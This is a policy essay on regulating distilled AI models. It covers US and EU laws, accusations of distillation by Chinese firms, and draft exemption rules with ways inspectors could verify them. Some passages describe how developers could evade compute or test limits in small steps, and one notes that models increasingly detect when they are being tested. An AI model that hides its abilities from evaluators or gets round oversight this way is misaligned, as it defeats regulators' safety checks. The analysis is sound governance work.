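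Every developer could also use the same excuse, truthfully saying that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one somebody published. After ten such releases, the freely available models might be far more dangerous than anyone would have accepted in a single step.

### What defenders get

Software companies have gained a lot from the same abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security faults in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious faults it repaired in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and Mozilla's improved methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms.

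Those examples involve closed models, but open-weight ones help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing such models, thinks this is overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

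Cheap models probably favour defenders where updates are fast and automatic, and attackers where updates are slow. Mozilla can write a fix and send it to hundreds of millions of users, most of whom need to do very little. A hospital may depend on old machines that nobody can update without interrupting treatment, and attackers can learn from every published fix where those machines are weak.

In biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one model, for which even a much better model might not easily find a cure. Any cure would also have to be tested and manufactured before it reached patients. They accept that the spread of a few such abilities may be too dangerous to allow, and want governments to prepare ways of restricting them early. That danger would justify controls on particular abilities rather than on compression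 in general.

### Using the months in between

If an ability will spread anyway, delaying it is valuable only if people use the time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best systems can act before others have the same abilities without safeguards. Jyn credits Project Glasswing and Daybreak, two programmes connected with the leading American laboratories, with using this time to help companies, governments and charities find and fix faults in their software.

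Developers of open models can briefly delay a release themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the parameters for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Two weeks is enough to repair a few serious faults, but it gives little time to organisations that take months to install a repair.

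Preparation works best for software, because each repair permanently removes a fault. In biology, a few months would be enough to tighten some controls, such as checks on who orders genetic material, but probably not to develop and stockpile treatments. Preparation also depends on the developer recognising the dangerous ability in time, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may become apparent only after the public has the model.

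Compression can shorten the delay. If a laboratory publishes a capable small copy alongside its flagship, defenders get no advance access. But if it keeps the copy behind its own filters, cheaper access could lengthen the useful part of the delay, because more hospitals and small software projects could afford to have a model search their systems.

### Who holds power if small models are restricted

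Restrictions would also have drawbacks. Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation helps prevent the few companies with the most computing power and user data from dominating AI. He adds that these companies trained their models on other people's accumulated work, so giving them broad rights to stop others from learning from the results would concentrate power further.

A halt would worsen the concentration of AI capability, because companies that already had the strongest models would keep them and no newcomer could train a rival from scratch. Small copies might then be the only way for others to control models with comparable abilities. A hospital or law firm that runs an open-weight model can keep its records on its own machines, and no provider can alter or withdraw the model it relies on. Safety researchers also need access to a model's parameters for some of their work.

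Small copies would spread power less evenly than this suggests. Pilz and colleagues note that a slightly better model can bring disproportionate rewards in trading or litigation, where one side gains only by beating the other. The owner of the teacher model would keep that advantage. And when a company sells access to its student model through its own service, customers pay less but depend on the company as much as before.

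The danger of concentrating AI capability among a few organizations is a reason to tolerate some risk from every kind of small model, but it does not show that the risk is low. It is a strong reason not to restrict general assistants and ordinary programming tools. It is a much weaker reason not to restrict models that can design a pathogen, since very few people need that ability for a legitimate purpose and approved laboratories could have access without everyone else having it.

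### Making a student and publishing it

Many of these dangers come from publishing the student model rather than from compressing the teacher. A company that runs a student on its own servers can give it the same protections as the teacher, and can withdraw it if someone finds a dangerous use. It can also require organisations to register to use its most capable hacking models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An attacker would pay less per attempt than with the teacher but would still have to get past the same defences.

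A student model can be stolen even if its developer keeps it private. Toner observed that the size of a leading model's file, probably several terabytes, makes it harder to steal, though not impossible. A student with 32 billion parameters is easier to carry away, because at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. If it keeps a dangerous skill, it needs the same protection as its teacher.

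Once the large model is published, on the other hand, the most important decision has already been made, and restrictions on small copies are much less useful. People who have the model's parameters can remove its safeguards, rent enough chips to run it, or compress it themselves. Even under the MIRI draft, a compression run the size of DeepSeek's would not be monitored.

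## How existing and proposed laws treat distilled models

No halt proposal has become law, but legislators have already had to decide how narrower laws should treat distilled models. Some of these laws place safety duties on the developers of powerful models, and they can cover a student model because of the teacher it was distilled from or the computation used to train it. Under a separate group of American measures, the treatment of distillation depends only on whether the teacher's owner gave permission.

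### New York's clause on distilled models

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It required large developers to write a safety plan for their frontier models, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or a model's own criminal conduct.

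The signed text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also included any model made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, at average published US cloud computing prices.

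The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This is very nearly compression distillation, so the clause singled out successful compression for regulation rather than exempting it. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, since a copy with similar capabilities can do similar damage. The act restricted the release of such copies but did not prohibit making them.

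The $5 million condition would have left out most student models. If a chip costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, and runs as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, 10^22 FLOP costs about $5,600. Training the largest R1 student would have cost about $3,000. A 70-billion-parameter student trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would have cost about $3.5 million, or $7 million if the chips ran half as fast. The clause could have covered the larger students that leading companies train from scratch, but not a cheap fine-tuning run that gives an existing model a dangerous skill.

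Other parts of the definition narrowed it further. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the 10^26 threshold, so its students would have been outside the act whatever they cost. A student distilled from another student would also have been outside the act unless its immediate teacher had met that threshold. The word "smaller" excluded students of the same size as their teachers, and "supervised" arguably excluded students trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's grades. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so an outsider who copied a frontier model for $6 million would have had no duties.

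Law firms gave conflicting accounts of the clause. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2 January 2026) omits the $5 million condition and treats the clause as part of the final law, although legislators had already agreed to amend the act. Alston & Bird gave the condition correctly, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* presents $5 million as the amount a large developer had to spend on a single frontier model. An earlier State Senate version of the bill used the figure that way, which may explain the confusion. Cooley and the National Law Review also mention a requirement for annual independent audits, which does not appear in the signed text.

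On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that repeals and replaces the original article. Cooley confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so the law now mainly requires developers to publish and report information. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

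### What counts towards a model's computation

The amended New York law adds up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention the computation used to train a teacher model. A 70-billion-parameter student trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would therefore reach only about a sixteenth of the 10^26-operation threshold, even if its teacher were far above it. The student would need about 240 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

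The law could cover one distilled model but not another that is equally capable, depending on how each was made. Suppose a company removes half the layers of a frontier model and repairs the rest by distillation, much as Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT. Because the company has modified an existing model, the original training run arguably still counts and the student is still a frontier model. If the company instead trains a new network of the same size on the teacher's outputs, the teacher's run does not count and the student falls outside the law.

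Cooley warns that later fine-tuning could push a model over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A large reinforcement learning run could do this, but distillation rarely will. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into its largest student model took less than a ten-thousandth of that compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley says New York took its new definition nearly word for word from the California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws use the same computation threshold. Both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that distils somebody else's model may earn much less than that.

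The 22 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 threshold and uses almost the same wording to count later modifications. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold as algorithms and chips improve, but could not lower it, even if distillation made a much smaller training run dangerous.

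The American laws also differ in how they treat abilities that are already available elsewhere. Under New York's amended law, a developer need not count the risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same advice. The FRONTIER draft has a similar exclusion, but its description of help with weapons refers simply to assistance "that is not publicly available", which might let a developer point to an open-weight model.

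The European Union's AI Act can cover small models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. Training a 7-billion-parameter distilled model from random parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would therefore count as general-purpose, but the act would not presume that it poses systemic risk.

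The act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which can greatly increase the total for a distilled model. If a teacher with 70 billion parameters generated all 15 trillion tokens for that student, generating them would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the computation used to train the student, and it would bring the total to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The preamble does not list the computation used to train the teacher. The European count therefore falls between the MIRI draft's, which leaves out the teacher entirely, and Aguirre's, which includes all the computation that went into the teacher.

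Under the European guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A developer who repeated the distillation of the largest R1 student would use far less than that and would not become a provider, even though the student's new skills came from a much stronger teacher.

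| Law or bill | When it covers a distilled student | Treatment of the teacher's computation |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as signed | Teacher above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; student above $5 million | Teacher's training helps decide whether the student is covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended, and SB 53 | Student itself above 10^26 FLOP | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act draft | Student itself above 10^26 FLOP | Not mentioned in the definition |
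| EU AI Act and guidelines | Generally above 10^23 FLOP, with more duties above 10^25 | Includes generating the data |

New York's original clause accounted for the abilities a student model can gain from computation done elsewhere, but its cost condition excluded the cheapest transfers. The American definitions that replaced or followed it are easier to apply and mostly do not depend on where a student's abilities came from. In practice, they do not cover most compressed models because the models are small, not because legislators have decided that such models are harmless or add nothing to the frontier.

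### The House bill on "model theft"

American legislators have taken a different approach to foreign companies that distil American models without permission. The dispute grew after February 2026, when Anthropic published a report accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude fraudulently. OpenAI made similar accusations. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then began sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation".

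On 15 April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction counts only if the person responsible bypassed the owner's access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broke terms that specifically prohibit this use of the model. Training that follows the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is not an attack.

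The State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies involved, and would publish a list of attackers. Officials would then consider adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American exports. The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States. These provisions apply to foreign companies, even those in friendly countries, but not to an American company that breaks an American rival's terms. They protect only closed models with American owners, so anyone could still distil R1 or a published Llama model.

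The bill's wording closely resembles *A Narrow Path*'s condition that no AIs improve other AIs. Both would cover a student model trained on a teacher model's answers. Under the bill, however, this training is lawful if the owner consents, and the student's size and skill don't matter.

Whether distillation is allowed depends largely on AI companies' own terms. The Straits Times reports that developers tolerate distillation to make smaller, less advanced systems but forbid using it to copy a leading model without authorisation. A company could change which distillation counts as an attack by rewriting its terms, without Congress passing a law.

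Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects to this part of the bill because terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and prohibit some conduct that poses little security risk. She would have the bill punish deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction instead, and explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence before it names a company as an attacker, because the accusations may come mainly from that company's competitors.

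Maldonado supports passing an amended version of the bill. She gives three reasons for concern about adversarial distillation: foreign competitors benefit from research they did not pay for, the copied abilities may have military uses, and the copies may lack the original safeguards. The first reason is about fairness and investment and would apply even if every copied ability were harmless.

### From the White House memorandum to the NIST bill

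The White House took up the issue a week after Huizenga introduced his bill. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memorandum of 23 April from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. This was probably NSTM-4, which, according to Maldonado, designated foreign distillation campaigns a threat to national security. Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, which leaves open the possibility that the copies are weaker than they look.

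The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill unanimously. In June, an amendment was filed to add the bill's provisions to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

On 22 July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior official had accused Moonshot AI of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 only in June, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last weeks of K3's training. That is enough time to fine-tune K3 on Fable's answers, but Moonshot would still have done most of the work of building the model without them.

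*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, went further. It accuses six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also repeat the accusation about Kimi K3.

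MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspected a lawful customer, that customer could train a worse student model without knowing why.

On 22 October members of both parties proposed a more modest bill. Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help counter foreign distillation. The bill would also produce federal guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. The guidance would help developers protect their models, but it would not decide which kinds of distillation should be lawful.

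In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the federal government to pass Huizenga's bill, which was still not law. By then the Democrats had won majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that voters seemed to want action on AI but that it was unclear what form it would take. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January must start again in the new one.

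Lau and colleagues report that legislators were also pressing for stricter controls on AI chips in the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the House had passed its version by mid-October. Chip controls would limit how much computing foreign developers can use, but a distillation run the size of DeepSeek's needs few chips.

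California's AI law is in force and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027, though Cooley notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Neither state's definition of a frontier model addresses unauthorised distillation.

### How much distillation contributed

The agencies and their critics disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much it contributes, and Toner told the Senate committee that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

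The agencies base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how well their models would have performed without it. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek's test of its 32-billion-parameter student came close, but no comparable experiment exists for the flagship models in the dispute.

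The reported amount of data fits either view. DeepSeek's student models improved greatly after training on only 4.3 billion tokens, so a few billion tokens from a strong teacher could make a model much better at reasoning or programming. But those students started from capable base models, and pre-training a large model takes trillions of tokens. Distillation could therefore be crucial to particular skills without being central to the whole project.

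Some details in the advisory also weaken its case. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they gave. Their list of Moonshot's sources includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI has published. Training on that model's outputs would not be an attack under Huizenga's bill, which covers only closed models.

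The main accusation could still be true despite these errors. The agencies may have classified evidence, and Anthropic's report described large amounts of suspicious traffic. But supporting a claim about how much distillation contributed requires accurate dates and a way to separate its effect from that of the companies' own work, and the published account is weak on both.

The agencies reasonably call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to reach the same ability without a teacher model.

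How much a model's skill depends on distillation also affects the case for restricting diffusion. The agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. Z.ai's GLM models were among the strongest open-weight models at hacking that year. If distillation was essential to that skill, stopping it could give defenders more months with better tools than attackers. If it only saved Z.ai some time, defenders would gain less time.

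### What an owner's permission leaves out

Officials who condemn these campaigns still accept ordinary distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it a "legitimate and useful technique". Huizenga's bill describes authorised training as a legitimate research method, and Maldonado wants policymakers to regulate harmful conduct without restricting the technique. The laboratories that complain about copying also distil their own models, as Google does for Gemini Flash. More than 60 companies signed a letter defending distillation as widely used, but for these reasons they disagree with the officials less than it might seem.

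It is easy in public argument to confuse distillation with the use of false accounts to carry it out. Hansen describes distillation as a company using false accounts to train its model on an existing one. DistilBERT would not count as distilled under that definition. A law based on the definition would not cover a company that openly distils its own model, but a ban on "distillation" inspired by it could forbid far more than its supporters intend.

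This agreement supports an exemption only in part. Officials call distillation legitimate when the owner consents, but consent does not show whether a student model advances the frontier. A laboratory may use its strongest model to write training material for a stronger successor without anyone else's permission, because it owns both models. Huizenga's bill does not prohibit this, although it is the process that a ban on AI-trained AI is meant to prevent. Yet the bill could penalize a foreign company for making a small student that is worse than its teacher at everything.

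Whether the owner authorised a distilled model is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The owner of a model that can break into computers could lawfully distil it and publish the student's parameters, and that student would be as dangerous as one made by a thief. An unauthorised student might only be able to translate recipes. A safety law would have to be based on what the student can do and which safeguards it has.

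Enforcing a permission requirement for distillation might even speed up growth at the frontier. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. If that is right, stronger protection would make new frontier models more profitable and encourage companies to build them. Hansen hopes that protection would instead give time to develop American models safely. That depends on whether companies use a longer lead to slow down, which Huizenga's bill does not require.

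## Ways to write an exemption and how each handles the same cases

A ban on AI-trained AI that exempts harmless copies must define them in a way an inspector can apply. The definition could refer to the training run, the student model, the teacher model or how the developer releases the result. Each choice mistakenly exempts some models and bans others.

### Six draft rules

The sentences below are illustrations that appear in no law or published proposal. Each relies on a single condition so that its faults are easy to see.

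1. Compute rule: a student is exempt if its training takes less than 10^22 FLOP.
2. Size rule: a student is exempt if it has fewer parameters than its teacher.
3. Test rule: a student is exempt if it scores no higher than its teacher on an official set of tests.
4. Teacher rule: a student is exempt if its teacher is below an official danger threshold for skills such as hacking and weapons design.
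5. Safeguards rule: a student is exempt for as long as its developer keeps the parameters private and guards the student at least as well as the teacher.
6. Duties rule: a student is exempt if its developer accepts every legal duty that applies to the teacher.

The compute rule uses the level below which the MIRI draft leaves training unmonitored, and the duties rule resembles the clause that New York repealed. The test rule resembles part of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has lighter requirements for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". For example, developers need not publish summaries of their safety reports for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

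### Four cases

Two of the cases, DistilBERT and the 32-billion-parameter student of R1, are real models. Both are generally weaker than their teachers, which anyone can download, so a good rule should exempt them. DistilBERT's training took 720 chip-hours, or at most about 3 × 10^20 FLOP if the chips ran at top speed. Training the R1 student would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming three passes through DeepSeek's examples.

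The "private student" is a cheaper version of a developer's own flagship model, available only through the developer's interface. Suppose it has 70 billion parameters, was trained from random initial values using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and is weaker than the flagship. A good rule should exempt it too.

The "dangerous student" is a hypothetical model whose teacher is past the danger threshold. Its developer fine-tuned an existing open-weight model on the teacher's answers, using about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and published the result. The student is weaker than its teacher but can still do serious harm, so a good rule should not exempt it.

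| Rule | DistilBERT | R1 student | Private student | Dangerous student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt (wrong) | Exempt (wrong) |
| Size | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt (wrong) |
| Test | Exempt on its average score | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt (wrong) |
| Teacher | Exempt | Exempt | Wrongly refused if the flagship is past the threshold | Not exempt |
| Safeguards | Not exempt (wrong) | Not exempt (wrong) | Exempt | Not exempt |
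| Duties | Exempt | Exempt with R1's duties | Exempt with the flagship's duties | Depends on the duties |

### Where the rules go wrong

The compute rule doesn't exempt the private student because training a network from random parameters takes a lot of computation, even if the resulting model is weak. It exempts the dangerous student because it doesn't count the computation used to pre-train the base model or train the teacher. No other compute limit would correct both errors, since the private student, which is harmless, took nearly 8,000 times as much computation as the dangerous one.

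Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest lowering compute thresholds about tenfold for distilled models, because a student can be up to ten times smaller than its teacher. That would lower the limit here to 10^21 FLOP. The dangerous student would still be exempt, and the R1 student would be exempt after one pass through its examples but not after two. The computation saved by distillation also varies too much for a single correction. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a student that took 50 times less computation than its teacher, and fine-tuning the R1 student took more than 1,000 times less than training R1.

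The size rule gets three cases right, but only because all four students are small. It would also exempt a small model that overtook its teacher through later reinforcement learning. People can also dispute which parameters to count. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its 70-billion-parameter student is smaller than R1 in total parameters but larger in parameters used per token.

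The test rule compares the student only with the teacher, so it exempts the dangerous student, which is slightly weaker than its teacher but still dangerous. The European approach instead starts from a model the developer has already shown to be safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing three sizes of Claude together. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

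A stricter test rule, under which the student may not beat its teacher on any test, would exclude some harmless copies by chance. If a weaker student had a 10 per cent chance of beating its teacher by luck on each of nine independent tests, it would have a 61 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Nine is the number of tasks on which Sanh and colleagues compared DistilBERT with BERT.

The teacher rule denies an exemption to the private student if the flagship it was distilled from is past the danger threshold, even though both models have the same protections. It would also deny one to a small translation model distilled from the same flagship, even if that model kept no dangerous skills.

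Under the safeguards rule, DistilBERT and the R1 student do not qualify, only because their developers published them. The rule also sets no limit on how capable a private student may become, a fault that none of the four cases shows. A laboratory could train its next flagship model on the outputs of its current one, keep the new model behind an interface and claim the exemption.

How well the duties rule works depends on what the duties require. New York's amended law mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so the dangerous student's developer could comply and still release the student. If the teacher's duties included keeping its parameters secure, publishing the student would end the exemption. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating a student whenever its teacher's training exceeded the compute threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Otherwise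 a company could keep a large model in-house and sell only its lightly regulated students.

Inherited duties would have to come from a statute, because contracts do not bind everyone who distils a model. Tiwari (2026) points out in *Learning or Extraction?* that a provider's terms bind the customer who accepted them. A developer who buys the teacher model's answers from a data broker may break no contract.

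### What an inspector would have to see

| Rule | Evidence | When an inspector can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training code, amount of data, chip records | Before training, with checks during it |
| Size | Designs of both models | Before training |
| Test | Test results for both models | After training |
| Teacher | Teacher's identity and test results | Before training |
| Safeguards | Security, filters, account checks and release plans | Continuously after training |
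| Duties | Teacher's identity and proof that the developer meets each duty | Partly before training, then continuously |

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways that governments could check compliance with a ban on AI research. He takes no position on which research to ban, but many of the methods would also work for checking compliance with an exemption. One is pre-registration, in which developers submit their plans for review before they start. A developer who registered a run as compression and then added reinforcement learning would find it hard to claim that the change was accidental.

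The MIRI draft, which Scher co-wrote, shows how much a thorough review would involve. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, it would let the technical body review the code and data, request copies of the partly trained model, and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. An inspector with the code and data can count the model's parameters and estimate the run's FLOP in advance, which is enough to apply the compute and size rules.

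Checking that the developer follows the plan is harder. A paper in MIRI's research summary describes software that detects AI training from a chip's memory and power use, without reading the data. The software works only on chips that inspectors monitor. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Eight H100s could train the R1 student once on all its examples in little more than a day.

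#### Identifying the teacher

Every rule except the compute rule depends on knowing which model was the teacher. The simplest evidence is a record of each prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it. Inspectors might be able to test such records by running a sample of the prompts through the declared teacher and comparing the answers. Another paper in MIRI's summary shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they know enough about the hardware and software it ran on. A match would confirm which model wrote the sample, but not that the developer had declared all of the training data. Scher says methods for proving which data trained a model need more research before inspectors can use them.

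If the records are missing or false, an investigator can look for traces of the teacher in the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same family. For each answer y that a candidate teacher gives to a prompt x, they calculate

score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y),

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average penalties per token that the earlier model and the student receive when they predict the answer. A high score means the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's text.

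The comparison matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student's penalty is 0.8 on answers from teacher A and 0.7 on answers from teacher B. Teacher B looks like the better match. But if the earlier model's penalties were 1.2 and 0.9, the student has improved by 0.4 on A's answers and only 0.2 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher. (These figures are invented.)

Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had distilled, with four candidate teachers for each, and identified the right teacher almost every time. Without the earlier model, the same measure never identified two of the three teachers they had used. But the tests covered only students that had one teacher and no further training after distillation. The method also requires a list of candidate teachers and a suitable earlier model, so it would suit an investigation better than a routine check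 of every small model.

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's text that readers do not notice. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a student on 40,000 watermarked texts and found the pattern in about 80 per cent of what it wrote. The detector wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark. However, Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove watermarks. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that watermarks also cannot help with text collected before the owner added them.

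A student model may also have teachers its developer doesn't know about. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found companies and universities using OpenAI models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model on R1's answers can name R1 as a teacher, but may be unable to list every AI that contributed to the base model. A workable exemption would probably have to depend only on training after a fixed date.

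#### Tests and safeguards

The teacher rule has a practical advantage over the test rule because evaluators can test the teacher before distillation begins and use the result for all its students. Under the test rule, evaluators can test each student only after it has been trained, so its exemption would be provisional and the developer would keep it private until testing finished.

Neither kind of test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. He would treat an unexplained rise in scores as a reason to investigate. But an exemption needs evidence that a student has not gained an ability, and low scores are weak evidence of that.

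Under the safeguards rule, inspectors would have to keep checking that the safeguards were in place for as long as the student model existed. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so a developer might lose the exemption through theft rather than by its own decision. Inspectors could not then recover every copy.

Whistleblowers could help with all six rules at little cost, because engineers often know things that records do not show. Scher's example is a programme run by an American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

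### Small steps and weak tests

A developer could evade the compute rule by splitting one large run into several small ones. Adding up all the training a student receives would address this, but a limit set as a percentage of the original training run would still allow too much. For ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the computation towards a threshold once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original run, whether in one run or several. If pre-training a 32-billion-parameter base model took 15 trillion tokens, a developer could train it on DeepSeek's examples more than 500 times before reaching 15 per cent. A fixed limit on each student's total compute would be much harder to evade.

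A developer can also get around the test rule in small steps. Suppose the rule lets a student score up to 2 per cent above its teacher, to allow for measurement error, and each student then becomes the next teacher. After ten rounds the latest model could score 22 per cent above the first, even though every round stayed within the margin. Comparing each student with the original teacher would prevent this. The size rule has the same weakness, because a developer could make each model slightly smaller than the last and use further training to make it slightly better.

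The teacher rule could fail when a developer distills several specialist models into one student, because each teacher might be below the danger threshold while the student that combines their skills is above it. A developer could also pass a dangerous teacher's skills through an intermediate model that appears weak under light testing. Inspectors would therefore need to know about earlier teachers as well as the immediate one, and to test any student with several teachers.

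Both rules would give developers a reason to test badly. They would benefit from a high score for the teacher under the test rule, because it leaves more room for the student, but from a low score under the teacher rule. They could skew the score either way by using easy questions, allowing too few attempts or making little effort to draw out a model's best work. An independent evaluator should test both models with equal effort and include dangerous skills in the tests, because general scores may hide them.

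A company might avoid the duties rule by giving the student to a smaller firm that the law doesn't cover. Duties that follow the model, whoever owns it, would prevent this. Under the safeguards rule, a developer could qualify while the student was private and then publish it, so the permission would have to end before publication.

### Combinations and their costs

Each rule addresses a different objection. The test rule addresses the worry that a student will surpass its teacher, and the teacher rule addresses the worry that dangerous skills will spread. The safeguards rule addresses the loss of protections outside the model, such as filters and account checks. An exemption that addresses all three objections has to combine rules, and the combination can differ for published and private models.

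For student models that developers want to publish, the best combination is probably the teacher rule and the compute rule. Scher suggests that an agreement might restrict which models can generate synthetic training data. A regulator could do this by testing popular teachers and listing those below the danger threshold. Anyone could then distil from a listed teacher, up to a total of 10^22 FLOP per student. The exemption would cover training on the teacher's outputs but not reinforcement learning with rewards from elsewhere, which could make the student more capable than its teacher.

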